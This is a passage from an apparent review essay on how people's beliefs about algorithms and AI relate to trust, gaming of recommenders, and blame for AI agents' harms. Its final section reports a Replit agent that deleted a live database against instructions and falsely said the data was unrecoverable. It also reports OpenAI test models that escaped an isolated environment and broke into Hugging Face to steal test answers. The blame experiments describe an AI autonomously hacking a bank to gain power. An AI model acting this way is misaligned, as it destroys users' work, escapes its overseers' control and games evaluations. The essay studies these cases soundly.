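Users' beliefs and a chatbot's replies can also influence each other within one conversation. MIT News describes a feedback loop in which people who thought the chatbot was caring wrote more positively and so received more positive replies, while the opposite happened to people who thought it was manipulative. The published figures support the negative loop better than the positive one. With GPT-3, the messages of people who thought the chatbot was manipulative became clearly more negative as the conversation went on, as did its replies, but the messages of people who thought it was caring did not become clearly more positive. The researchers grouped people by their beliefs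 at the end, so a conversation that was going badly may also have convinced some of them that the chatbot was manipulative.

Measuring the theory first can reduce this problem. Banks and Li asked people about the companion's mind before the conversation. Those who thought it had agency later saw more potential for it to help them grow, and those who thought it could feel saw more potential for being in sync with it. These beliefs cannot have come from the conversation, though they may have come from earlier experience with other chatbots.

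Among the 401 online workers in Tully and colleagues' studies, those who reported using AI most knew less about it. Reverse causation would probably hide this pattern instead of creating it, because people who use AI more have more chances to learn about it.

### Saying and doing

Another problem is that both measures usually come from the same questionnaire, and some people tend to choose high numbers whatever the question. Suppose this habit accounts for a fifth of the variation in answers about a theory and a fifth of the variation in answers about trust, and the rest is unrelated. The two sets of answers will then have a correlation of 0.2, although the theory has nothing to do with trust. By the formula above, a researcher could guess people's answers about trust correctly 56% of the time without learning anything about how theories work.

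Random measurement error can also hide a real link between a person's theory and their trust. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its results that reflects real differences between people. If the questions about the theory have a reliability of 0.5 and the questions about trust 0.8, a true correlation of 0.47 will appear as about 0.3, because random error multiplies it by √(0.5 × 0.8). Low reliability is a risk when measuring folk theories, because an interview and a drawing may suggest that the same person holds different theories.

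Tully and colleagues avoided part of the problem by using a knowledge test, where a habit of choosing high numbers does not help. But a student who clicks through without reading will do badly on a test and may also give odd answers about assignments. In their study of undergraduates, 42% failed an attention check. The result remained statistically significant without those students.

People can also mean different things when they say they trust a system. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a questionnaire whose answers fell into two related groups, closeness (emotional connection) and reliance. Even the reliance questions ask what people think, so they do not measure behavior. Whether people had encountered misleading answers was not a key part of either group. A theory that a chatbot cares might predict closeness well but reliance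 poorly.

People can also draw opposite conclusions from one theory. In interviews for *Generative Confidants* (2026), 22 people who used generative AI for emotional support described building a mental model of it to decide what to discuss with it. Some trusted it because it was a machine and so seemed objective. Some also kept in mind that it was a machine without feelings, to limit their trust. Knowing only that someone thinks of a chatbot as a machine would not be enough to predict whether that belief makes them trust it more or less.

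A change in what people say about a system may not change how they use it. Khadpe and colleagues found no significant differences in the kinds of words people used in chat logs with a bot under different labels, although their opinions of the bot differed a good deal. People did write more to a bot with a warm label, about 101 words compared with 82.

In the first of Chen and colleagues' two studies, the videos shifted stated trust by up to half a point. In the second, with different participants, they barely changed how often people accepted answers from Theta, a fictional model. People accepted 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of those that contradicted themselves. Whether an answer contradicted itself therefore predicted acceptance far better than which video the person had watched.

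## Does a person's theory predict misuse?

Misuse and disuse are behaviors, unlike stated trust. The terms come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997), a review of research on how people work with automatic equipment. The review describes misuse as over-reliance. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when their automatic navigation system failed, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. An example of disuse is the paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers.

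Misuse in this sense need not be malicious, and someone who writes scam emails with a chatbot may not be misusing it, because they may be relying on it for something it does well. Parasuraman and Riley found that trust, workload and risk can all influence whether people use automation, but that these factors interact and people differ so much that any one person's behavior is hard to predict.

Feeds and chatbots make a third behaviour common, in which users work around or game the system. They change what they put in to get a different result, rather than accepting the output or rejecting the system.

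### Hackers, viruses and home computers

Home computer security was an early test of whether folk theories affect behaviour, because many people ignore the plentiful advice experts give them. *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (Wash, 2010) identified eight folk models, four of viruses and other malicious software and four of hackers. People used them to decide which security software to use and which expert advice to follow. In one model, hackers are criminals who go after "big fish", meaning rich or important targets. Someone who believes this can reasonably conclude that nobody will bother with their computer, and skip the advice. They would have more reason to follow it if they thought of hackers as opportunistic burglars.

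Wash also used the models to explain why botnets are hard to eliminate. A botnet is a network of computers that criminals control remotely, often to attack other people's machines. The owner of an infected computer may notice nothing wrong. If they expect a virus to delete files or crash the computer, and a hacker to steal from them personally, they have little reason to look for botnet software.

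In *Too Much Knowledge?*, Wash and Rader (2015) surveyed a large representative sample of American internet users about what they thought caused security problems and what they did to protect their computers. Many held only weak beliefs about viruses and hackers, and these people were the least likely to report taking protective action. So it may matter whether someone has a definite theory, as well as which theory they have. Sawaya, Sharif and colleagues (2017) reached a similar conclusion in their cross-cultural study of security behaviour, *Self-Confidence Trumps Knowledge*.

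The survey has two weaknesses as evidence that beliefs cause behaviour. Wash and Rader found that both beliefs and behaviour differed between demographic groups, so something like age or education might produce each separately. The survey also relied on people's reports of their own behaviour, and someone with firm opinions about hackers may be more inclined to say that they update their software. Answers to one standard security questionnaire do help predict who will visit malicious websites, but records of people's past behaviour predict it considerably better.

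People also ignore advice for reasons that involve no theory of hackers. They reject it because it is inconvenient or sounds like marketing, or because they expect a service provider to keep them safe. When they accept advice, they often do so because they trust the person who gave it, without judging the advice itself.

### Knowing how a writing assistant works

If misuse comes from misunderstanding, people who understand a system better should catch more of its mistakes. This seems to happen with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Drivers who understand its logic are better at overriding it when it does something unsafe than drivers who only know how to operate it.

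Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tested the same idea on an AI writing assistant. They recruited 48 people who knew little about such tools and randomly assigned half of them to watch a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained that a language model produces likely continuations of the text, which the software filters before showing them to the user. A quiz afterwards showed that the second group understood the mechanism better.

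Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. When they pressed Tab, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue. Two of every five suggestions contained a deliberate spelling or grammar mistake. The researchers expected the people who knew how the assistant worked to accept fewer faulty suggestions and write letters with fewer mistakes.

| What the researchers measured | People who knew how it worked, compared with the others |
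|---|---|
| Requests for suggestions, share accepted, editing of accepted text, instructions to the assistant, share of the letter they wrote themselves | No clear difference |
| Errors in the finished letter, per word | More (d = 0.67) |
| Faulty suggestions accepted, per word of the letter | More |
| Faulty suggestions as a share of all those accepted | Higher, but borderline |
| Relevance, flow and tone of the letter | No clear difference |
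| How easy they found the assistant to use | Easier (d = 0.60), but not after correction for testing several ratings |

The people who understood the assistant better made more mistakes with it. If errors follow bell curves, knowing only which video someone had watched would let an observer guess whether their letter had more errors than the midpoint between the two groups, and be right about 63% of the time. The equivalent figure for a typical correlation between a theory and trust is about 60%.

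Rismani and colleagues suggest that an explanation may act as a sign of competence, so that people feel they understand the system and check it less. The explanation may also have misled them, because someone told that the software filters its suggestions could think it removes the bad ones, when it actually removed duplicates and blocked content.

The result is tentative, and a pilot with eight people found the opposite. In the pilot, faulty suggestions made up 11% of those accepted by people who knew how the assistant worked, and 22% of those accepted by the others. In the main study, 16 of the 24 people who saw the shorter video were native English speakers, compared with 10 of the 24 who saw the longer one. That difference could be chance, but native speakers may make fewer errors of their own. The researchers found no sign that native language explained which suggestions people accepted,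 but they did not report the same check for errors in the finished letters. Their analysis of faulty suggestions was also exploratory, since they did it after seeing the unexpected result. With 24 people in each group, the study could easily have missed moderate differences in the behaviours that appeared unchanged.

The contrast with cruise control probably depends on what the explanation helps people do. A driver who knows that the system may ignore a stationary car knows when to get ready to brake. Knowing that a language model predicts likely words doesn't help anyone spot a misspelling, which any careful reader can see. All 48 participants noticed that the assistant made mistakes. They said they chose suggestions mainly for style and relevance, and one accepted suggestions that "sounded like something I would write". This was true in both groups, which may be why they used the assistant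 so similarly.

### Asking a chatbot about the future

Fortune-telling is clearly a task for which chatbots are unfit, since they cannot know whom someone will marry. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, analysed 1,045 posts about fortune-telling with chatbots on the Chinese platforms Xiaohongshu and Weibo, and interviewed 20 people who had tried it. The most common topics were romance (27% of posts) and careers (23%). About 61% of the posts were positive, many of them praising the chatbot's accuracy, and only 6% were clearly negative.

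Despite this praise, the interviewees described the chatbot more as emotional support than as prediction. They filtered what it told them, and its predictions rarely changed their beliefs or decisions, though some reported subtle shifts in outlook and small changes in behaviour. An observer who relied on the praise alone would therefore overestimate how many users change jobs or end relationships on a chatbot's advice. People also tended to read vague answers as confirming what they already thought. Someone who has decided to quit their job may ask the chatbot, be told that change is coming, and then quit. They would seem to have relied on the chatbot, but they would have quit anyway.

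The posts probably make the chatbots look better than they are, because people share the matches, as they do with adverts that echo a conversation. The interviews may understate the chatbots' influence, since few people like to admit that a chatbot made a major decision for them.

Users also gave these chatbots personal details, commonly their date, time and place of birth. This may have had little to do with what they thought a chatbot was. Bazi, the most popular of the traditional methods they used, calculates a person's fortune from the time of birth, so a user who withheld it would get no reading. Beliefs probably matter more when people can choose how much to disclose, as the people interviewed for *Generative Confidants* could.

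### Coded spelling and boosted posts

Creators who fear a platform will suppress their posts often change how they write. On TikTok, for example, people write "unalive" for "kill" and "seggs" for "sex". This fits a fairly specific theory, that software scans posts for forbidden words. A creator who thought human moderators made the decision would have little reason to use a respelling that anyone can read, and one who thought the software understood a video's subject would have to avoid the subject. Coded spelling is therefore better evidence of what someone believes than a general complaint about shadowbanning.

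As a coded spelling such as "unalive" spreads, using it becomes weaker evidence that a person has a theory of the software. Once viewers know what it means, a new creator may use it just because everyone else does. Creators may also keep using it after it stops working, since a platform can add it to its list of filtered words.

Other users try to change what strangers see. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 people who used platforms with recommendations, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with posts, or avoided interacting with them, to influence other people's feeds. Some TikTok users who believed the Identity Strainer Theory did this to boost creators they thought the algorithm was suppressing. Readers on TikTok have organised similar campaigns for books by marginalised authors.

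Fedorova and colleagues used a mathematical model to work out when such a campaign would succeed. Many recommenders estimate what a person will like from the behaviour of similar people. If a small group of readers has unusual tastes and the software has little data on them, it may fail to learn those tastes and may recommend bestsellers instead. When enough mainstream readers deliberately engage with a niche book, the software gives that book more weight and can start recommending it to the people who would like it. But if the mainstream readers engage with niche books too much, the software will treat them as fans of those books, and their own recommendations will get worse.

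They then tried this on data from Goodreads, a website where readers record their books. They altered the records so that 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books also appeared to have read niche ones. A recommender trained on the altered records made better recommendations to niche readers, who had been getting poor ones, with little loss of accuracy overall. Few real campaigns could recruit so large a share of readers, but the result shows that the theory behind boosting can be sound. Boosting also produces more clicks and comments, so a platform that profits from engagement may benefit even when users mean it as a protest.

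### Fans who organise

Fans of pop idols in East Asia do this on a much larger scale. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, studied Chinese fan communities from 2021 to 2023. They followed 43 "core fans" from 12 fan clubs, who organise campaigns involving millions of people, and interviewed 15 general fans, who carry out the plans. Fans coordinate their likes, comments and reposts to make their idol trend, or play a song repeatedly on mute to push it up a chart.

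The platforms' responses suggest that some of the fans' theories were right. In December 2020 Weibo created a separate trending list for entertainment, after fan communities had repeatedly pushed celebrities onto the main one. In 2023 Melon, South Korea's leading music streaming service, stopped counting muted plays in its rankings, presumably because they had been affecting the results.

In these campaigns, a person's own theory doesn't always predict what they do. The core fans develop a shared understanding of the algorithm and persuade the others to act on it, while general fans have little influence over strategy. A general fan might play a song on mute all night because the club asked them to, with only a vague idea of how the chart works. The core fans' theory would predict that fan's behavior better than the fan's own theory would.

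Xiao and colleagues draw on earlier research to explain how groups use leaders, organisation and a shared identity to overcome the "free-rider problem". Economists would otherwise expect most fans to leave the work to others, because an idol's success benefits every fan whether or not they helped. Fans also get emotional satisfaction from supporting their idol, and on Weibo this work has become a normal part of being a fan. To predict who does it, a researcher would learn more from fan club membership than from people's theories of Weibo's trending list.

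### What people complained about on Twitter

Users may also resist a system openly. In February 2016 BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would soon use an algorithm to rank posts by relevance instead of showing them in chronological order. Users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter, though Twitter later added only some smaller features to promote relevant tweets. DeVito and colleagues collected 102,827 English-language tweets from the five days after the report. They sorted 10,050 by hand, based on the complaint and any theory of the algorithm in each, then trained software to sort the rest.

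About 23% of the tweets in the hand-sorted set expressed a theory. Most of these theories were what DeVito and colleagues call abstract, such as "Algorithms ruin everything", which gives no idea of how an algorithm would choose tweets. The other 31% of theories were operational, meaning they included a basis for the choice, such as popularity, relevance to the user or the company's priorities.

More specific theories tended to go with more specific complaints. The table gives four examples from the hand-sorted tweets.

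| Complaint | Theory | Share of these complaints with that theory | Share of all theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter is only after money | The feed will show what Twitter wants people to see | 69% | 11% |
| Twitter is ruined and nothing can stop it | The feed will favour popular tweets | 30% | 12% |
| Twitter is copying another platform | The feed will work like that platform's | 36% | 5% |
| General anger, with no details | The algorithm will change things somehow | 47% | 34% |

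*The shares leave out tweets that expressed no theory.*

Across all the complaints and theories, the link is modest. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, is about 0.26 (calculated from the published figures), and about 0.21 in the tweets that the software sorted. Part of the link comes from the method. DeVito and colleagues read the complaint and the theory from the same short tweet, so a single statement, such as that Twitter should stop copying Facebook, could count as both. The pattern also has exceptions. The most specific complaint, that the change would destroy a particular use of Twitter such as live commentary, most often came with the abstract theory that the new feed would simply not be chronological.

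DeVito and colleagues point out that the objection may have come before the theory. A sports fan who follows matches on Twitter has good reason to dislike any change to the order of tweets, and may then adopt a theory of the algorithm that justifies the objection. The theories also did little to distinguish opponents of the change from supporters, because fewer than 1% of the hand-sorted tweets were positive. About 9% of the reactions were resigned, and some of these users talked of finding another platform, but the tweets do not show how many left.

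### Theory, incentive and habit

The links in these studies are similar in size, but the evidence for them varies in strength. The gap in errors between the two groups of letter writers is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.32, close to the 0.26 for the Twitter protest. Rismani and colleagues randomly assigned people to different explanations, so unless the gap is due to chance, the explanations caused it. The Twitter figure comes from far more people but does not separate cause from effect. The security survey has the most representative sample of the three but relies on self-reported habits.

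Incentives often explain whether someone acts at all better than the person's theory does. The letter writers all had 20 minutes and the same job to apply for, and they asked for suggestions at about the same rate regardless of what they knew about the assistant. A home user who finds a security measure too much trouble may skip it even if they think of hackers as burglars. Habit can also be the better explanation, as when a creator copies a spelling from other videos.

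A theory is more useful for predicting which of several actions a motivated person will choose. Fans who want their idol to top a chart will replay songs on mute only if they, or the people directing them, believe that the chart counts muted plays. When Melon stopped counting them, anyone who knew how much the fans cared could have predicted that they would try something else, but an observer would have had to know what the core fans now thought the chart counted to predict what they would try.

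## How do people judge an AI agent's mistake in experiments?

When an AI agent causes harm, people can blame the agent, the person who gave it the task or the company that made it. Researchers mostly study this choice with vignette experiments, for instance by varying who decided on the harmful step.

### An AI that robs a bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five such experiments with British and American participants. In the basic story, a man asks an AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of accounts at a bank, which costs the bank and its customers millions of dollars. Participants rated the AI and the man from 0 to 100 on measures including how far each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the outcome.

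The 50 people in the first experiment rated the AI's blame at 78 and Brown's at 45. They also thought the AI had done more to cause the losses (80 against 42) and was better able to foresee them (68 against 38). In their written explanations, people most often mentioned intention or foresight (26%), autonomy (20%) and breaking a norm (18%).

In the second experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions of the story. The table shows how much blame they assigned.

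| Version | Blame for the AI | Blame for Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Brown tells the AI to get money by hacking the bank | 47 | 87 |
| Brown asks for money, and the AI chooses hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decides by itself to get money and to hack the bank | 73 | 49 |

The AI carries out the same hack in every version, but participants put most of the blame on whoever had chosen the hacking. In the last version, Brown only tells the AI about his political plans, without asking for anything, and the AI concludes that money would increase its influence on society. Participants blamed the AI equally whether it chose this goal of gaining power itself or went too far in carrying out a request. They also blamed Brown as much for confiding in the AI as for asking it for money. His average rating was 49, but ratings varied widely, with some people thinking him largely to blame and others hardly blaming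 him.

The result for the obedient AI is also surprising, because participants thought that Brown, who gave the order, had done more than the AI to cause the harm. In an earlier experiment by Lagnado and others, one person ordered a harmful act and another carried it out, and participants generally thought the person who carried it out had done more to cause the harm. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as a tool under Brown's control, whereas a person can refuse an order. But participants gave the AI 47 points of blame for obeying, which seems high if they saw it only as a tool.

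### The same act by a person and by an AI

In the third experiment, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. When the AI told Brown to make money by hacking the bank, participants rated his blame at 87 and the AI's at 57. When the AI told him only to make money, and the hacking was his own idea, they rated his blame at 94 and the AI's at 26.

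People blamed a human more than an AI for the same conduct. Brown received 94 points of blame for choosing to hack the bank, while the AI received 74. For making the vague request, Brown received 50 and the AI 26. When the instruction named the crime, Brown received 87 whether he gave the order or followed it.

The comparison is between separate groups of participants. In the reversed story, the AI wants the money to launch its own political campaign, which is odd enough that some people may not have taken the AI seriously as a culprit.

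### Adding the company that made it

The fourth experiment added the AI's developer. In one version, Brown orders the hack. The developer had found in testing that the AI could plan attacks on banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, Brown asks only for money and goes grocery shopping while the AI works. The developer had failed to test the system properly.

| Version | AI | Brown | Developer |
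|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hack, and the developer ignored a known danger | 49 | 88 | 78 |
| Brown asks for money, and the developer skipped proper tests | 68 | 36 | 82 |

In the second version, participants blamed the developer more than the AI that had robbed the bank. Mentioning the developer lowered Brown's blame rating from 50 to 36 but did not clearly change the AI's. Brown's rating fell even though the new story gave people another reason to blame him, since the developer expected users to supervise the AI and Brown had gone out.

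Participants blamed the developer about equally whether it had ignored a danger or failed to look for one. The developer was careless in both cases, so the experiment cannot show how much people would blame a careful one.

In the last experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When Brown had only asked for money, participants gave the tool a blame rating of 79, the language model 70 and Brown 28. Brown had received 45 to 50 in the earlier stories for doing exactly the same thing. Participants did not have to divide a fixed amount of blame, but they seemed to blame Brown less when there were more candidates. Those who read the split version were on average about eight years older than those who had read the original, which may explain some of the difference.

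### Where the AI's share of the blame goes

A court cannot make an AI system pay damages, because the law does not treat it as a person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what people do with the AI's share of the blame when they learn this. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases. In one, an AI system deletes business data from a shared server whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups. In another, an editor gives an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which later leaks it. The other two involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and a weight-loss plan that harmed a man with kidney problems.

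After some training in what counts as legal fault, the jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company offering the AI (the deployer). About 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Jurors did so in 40% of judgments about the manuscript and 37% about the deleted data, but only 16% about the kidnapping and 10% about the diet. In the manuscript and data stories, the company also helped cause the harm.

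The researchers then told the jurors that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three parties. Three jurors who had divided the fault identically in the manuscript case redistributed it in different ways.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
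| Another spread it in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| A third raised the victim and user and lowered the company | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the blame ends up with the victim or the user. How common this is depends on who should take that share. If an AI is like an employee, whose employer answers for everything the employee does wrong, the company should take all of it, and blame leaked in 73% of the judgments that had faulted the AI. If the AI is instead like a bankrupt defendant, whose share American courts commonly divide among the other parties in proportion to their fault, blame leaked in only 27%.

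Nguyen and colleagues compare this to the "moral crumple zone", anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term for putting excessive blame on the human operator nearest to an automated system that fails. The name comes from the part of a car that gives way in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. A user who is blamed for the AI's share of the fault as well as their own is in a similar position.

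The bank stories seem to point the other way, since mentioning the developer took blame off the user. This may be because Brown made a harmless request, while the editor had handed over someone else's manuscript, which gave jurors a reason to increase the editor's share of the blame. The jurors also had to make the shares add up to 100%, while Carro and Lagnado's participants could blame everyone heavily.

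Many more people accept the general idea that an AI can be responsible. In the Wisconsin survey, Eom and colleagues found that 65% of American adults at least somewhat agreed that generative AI should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions, and only 11% disagreed. Yet only 20% agreed that it can tell right from wrong, so at least 45% think it should be held responsible without agreeing that it has this ability. Some of them may have meant that its makers should answer for it, since the question did not offer the company as an alternative.

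### Cars, robots and health care

Many other studies have compared blame for machines and for people, with conflicting results. The table summarizes seven, by Hong, Franklin and colleagues, Awad and colleagues, Malle and colleagues, Stuart and Kneer, Furlough and colleagues, and Qiao and colleagues. The descriptions come from reviews of earlier research in *The AI Double Standard*, in Stedtler and Leventi's *Who is responsible?* (2025), and in papers by Carro and Lagnado and by Nguyen and colleagues.

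| Study | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hong | A self-driving car or a human driver causes an accident | More blame for the car |
| Franklin and colleagues | Automated and human drivers in difficult situations | More blame for the automated driver |
| Awad and colleagues | A person and an automated system share the driving, and both make a mistake | Less blame for the system |
| Malle and colleagues | A robot or a person refuses to sacrifice one life to save several | More blame for the robot |
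| Stuart and Kneer | A robot, a person or a company makes the same risky decision in farming | Less blame for the robot |
| Furlough and colleagues | A robot and a person are involved in a failure | An autonomous robot gets almost as much blame as the person, and a non-autonomous one about as much as the surroundings |
| Qiao and colleagues | An AI or a person in mental health care | Similar blame |

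Studies disagree about whether people blame AI more or less than humans partly because they make different comparisons. Some compare the AI with a person involved in the same event, while others compare it with a person in the same position. Carro and Lagnado made both comparisons using one story. Participants blamed the AI more than the man who had asked it for money (74 against 50), but less than they blamed a man who made the AI's choice himself (74 against 94).

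People's judgments also depend on who else they can blame. In Awad and colleagues' study, a human driver had also made a mistake, whereas Hong's readers judged the car by itself. Stuart and Kneer argue that after a bad outcome, people look for a human to hold responsible. *The AI Double Standard* cites studies in which people blamed service robots less than the firms that used them.

Perceived autonomy probably explains some of the remaining variation in blame, since Furlough and colleagues' participants blamed a robot far more when they thought it acted autonomously. But Stedtler and Leventi also cite an experiment in which people held a partner more responsible when it seemed to have less agency.

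Small details of a story can also change whether people judge an AI more or less harshly than a human. In the first experiment in *The AI Double Standard*, an assistant deliberately installs malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. Participants judged the assistant more harshly when it was a chatbot than when it was human. In the second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal and described simply as an AI or a human, and participants judged the AI less harshly than the human. More than the name changed between the experiments, so it is hard to say what reversed the result.

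Researchers also ask different questions. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. Researchers who asked only about responsibility would have missed this difference.

### How errors affect trust

Blame concerns a mistake that has already happened, while trust affects whether people will use the system again. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gives the example of a driver who gets stuck in traffic. If the driver chose the route, they will probably shrug off the mistake, but if the satnav chose it, they may stop using the satnav.

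"Algorithm Aversion" (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with about 2,400 participants. In three of them, people played a business school admissions officer and predicted how well real students had done. In the other two, they predicted the rankings of US states. Participants first saw how accurate a statistical model's forecasts were, how accurate a human's were, both or neither. They then chose whether the model or a human would make the forecasts that determined their bonus. The model was more accurate in every study, but people who had seen its forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. The human alternative was the participant in four studies and a stranger in the other, so vanity cannot be the whole explanation.

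The effect depends on what people think an algorithm is. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, cite an experiment in which, after a mistake, reliance on an algorithm that could learn fell no more than reliance on a person. People forgive a colleague's mistake partly because they expect the colleague to improve, but many assume software will repeat its mistakes. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites a finding that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its advice.

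Later research has found that people sometimes avoid algorithms and sometimes prefer them, depending on the context (*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, 2025). Rejecting an algorithm's advice also does not necessarily show distrust. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 45% of participants from the general public and 44% of cadets at the West Point military academy failed to follow an algorithm's correct advice, but the researchers could not tell whether these people distrusted it or were confident in their own answer.

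People's judgments also depend on the kind of error. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study in which people assumed that the same tasks are hard for AI as for humans. When an AI failed a task that people find easy, they concluded too readily that it was bad at everything. For example, an AI that miscounts the letters in a word may still be good at accounting, though a person who could not count them would probably make a poor accountant. This study comes closer to testing folk theories than most of the blame experiments do, because it traces people's reaction to a belief they already held.

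### Blaming every AI for one system's failure

Longoni and colleagues asked what people conclude about other AI systems after one fails. In 13 studies, 3,724 participants read about errors, some taken from real news reports, in public services such as unemployment benefits and fraud checks. Participants generalized an algorithm's error to another algorithm more than they generalized an official's error to another official. The researchers call this "algorithmic transference".

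The researchers attribute this effect to a belief that AI systems are all alike. People tend to see members of groups they don't belong to as more alike than members of their own. In a separate sample, 300 people rated from 1 to 7 how far they belonged to the same group as various officials and algorithms. Officials averaged 5.3 and algorithms 1.9. The effect depended on the belief that AI systems are alike, since it changed when the researchers drew attention to how much the systems differ. That belief is often wrong about public services, because agencies buy their systems from different companies or build their own.

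This could matter for public services. People usually cannot choose whether a person or an algorithm handles their claim, but they can decide not to apply, and Longoni and colleagues found that an algorithm's failure elsewhere could make them less likely to apply.

*The AI Double Standard* supports this only in part, and its two experiments involved deliberate harm rather than a mistake. In just one of them did an AI's misconduct affect judgments of other AIs more than a human's misconduct affected judgments of other humans. Besides distrusting other AIs, participants who read about the harmful assistant thought those AIs deserved less moral concern.

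### What the stories tell people

In most of these experiments, the story supplies details that readers would otherwise fill in with a folk theory. Carro and Lagnado's participants, for example, read that the AI had decided "autonomously" to hack. Someone who hears about a real incident often has to guess whether the agent chose a step or followed an order. A person who believes that AI can only do what humans tell it to, as many people in the Wisconsin survey did, may assume that Brown must have asked for the hack. The experiments show what people conclude once they accept a certain account of the AI but, like the experiments with the fictional assistant Corion, they don't show which account people would have chosen for themselves.

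Nguyen and colleagues did measure beliefs that participants already held. They asked jurors how far the AI systems they use in daily life can plan and control themselves, and how far those systems can feel pain and pleasure. The answers had correlations of only 0.12 and 0.11 with the fault the jurors gave the AI, and either could be due to chance. Even if the 0.12 correlation is real, someone using it to guess whether a juror blamed the AI more than most would be right only about 54% of the time.

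The facts of a story predict blame far better than folk theories do. If blame ratings follow bell curves, an observer who knew only whether Brown had ordered the hack or asked for money could guess whether someone's blame for Brown was above or below the midpoint between the two groups, and be right about 75% of the time. For blame of the AI, the figure is 67%. The comparison is a little unfair to folk theories, because answers to the question about planning and self-control were somewhat unreliable and two-thirds of the jurors rated their AI systems at zero for both pain and pleasure. Carro and Lagnado also cite a study by Joo in which people who saw more mind in an AI blamed it more and the human less.

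The jurors' comments suggest another reason the link is weak. One juror thought the AI that leaked the manuscript had some "latitude" of its own, and gave it 12% of the fault. Another thought it was "up to the deployer" to teach the AI not to reveal confidential information, but gave the AI 20%. The juror who thought the AI acted independently blamed it less, although that belief should lead to more blame.

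Few researchers have asked people about AI misconduct without first giving them a story. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 non-experts and began with general questions about what language models are and how people use them. Only about a third mentioned any bad behaviour then. Those who did mostly complained about wrong answers, unwanted interruptions, and systems that hid their sources or sounded sure of false information. One said that Microsoft's Copilot, which kept appearing uninvited, "feels very needy".

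Banks then showed them invented chats in which an AI behaved badly, for instance by going over a military commander's head or recommending a hotel inside a volcano. People easily found fault with these, usually because the AI had failed to do its job or had behaved in a socially jarring way. Few of their own complaints resembled a bank robbery, so ratings of Carro and Lagnado's AI may be a poor guide to how people would judge an agent that books the wrong hotel and insists the booking is correct.

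## How has the public reacted when real AI agents went wrong?

If the experiments on blame carry over to real events, people should blame an AI agent more when they hear that it acted on its own. People who see the agent as a tool should put more of the blame on the company behind it. Since many people think AI systems are much alike, one agent's failure should also lower their trust in others. Two incidents, in July 2025 and July 2026, provide some evidence about these predictions, although there was no control group for either.

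### A deleted database and an apology

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. On about the ninth day the agent deleted the app's live database, although Lemkin had told it to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

Lemkin posted the agent's explanations on X. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", called the deletion a catastrophic failure on its part and rated the damage 95 out of 100. It also wrote that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin recovered it with Replit's ordinary restore function. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, apologised, offered a refund and announced that Replit would keep test databases separate from live ones.

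The confession became the best-known part of the story. Reporters quoted it, and Business Insider reported in a headline that the agent had wiped a company's code and lied about it. Panicking and lying both require a mind, since panic involves fear and lying involves knowing the truth. But when asked why it did something, a language model produces a likely answer, and people who have just wrecked someone's work often say they panicked. The agent could have written the same words whether or not anything like panic had occurred, so they are very weak evidence that it did. The agent's false statement about recovery is a better guide to how far to trust its account.

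Lemkin wrote that Replit had gone rogue and that he would never trust it again, but a few days later he welcomed Masad's changes. "Replit" is the name of both the company and its agent, so it is hard to tell which one he blamed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The agent had carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that it had altered the public models, and did not yet know whose agent it was.

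Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent was its own. The company had been testing how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work for the test. They were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

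As with the flight-booking agent's 19-hour stopover, but on a much larger scale, the models pursued the goal of the test in a way that defeated its purpose. Scores based on stolen answers do not measure skill.

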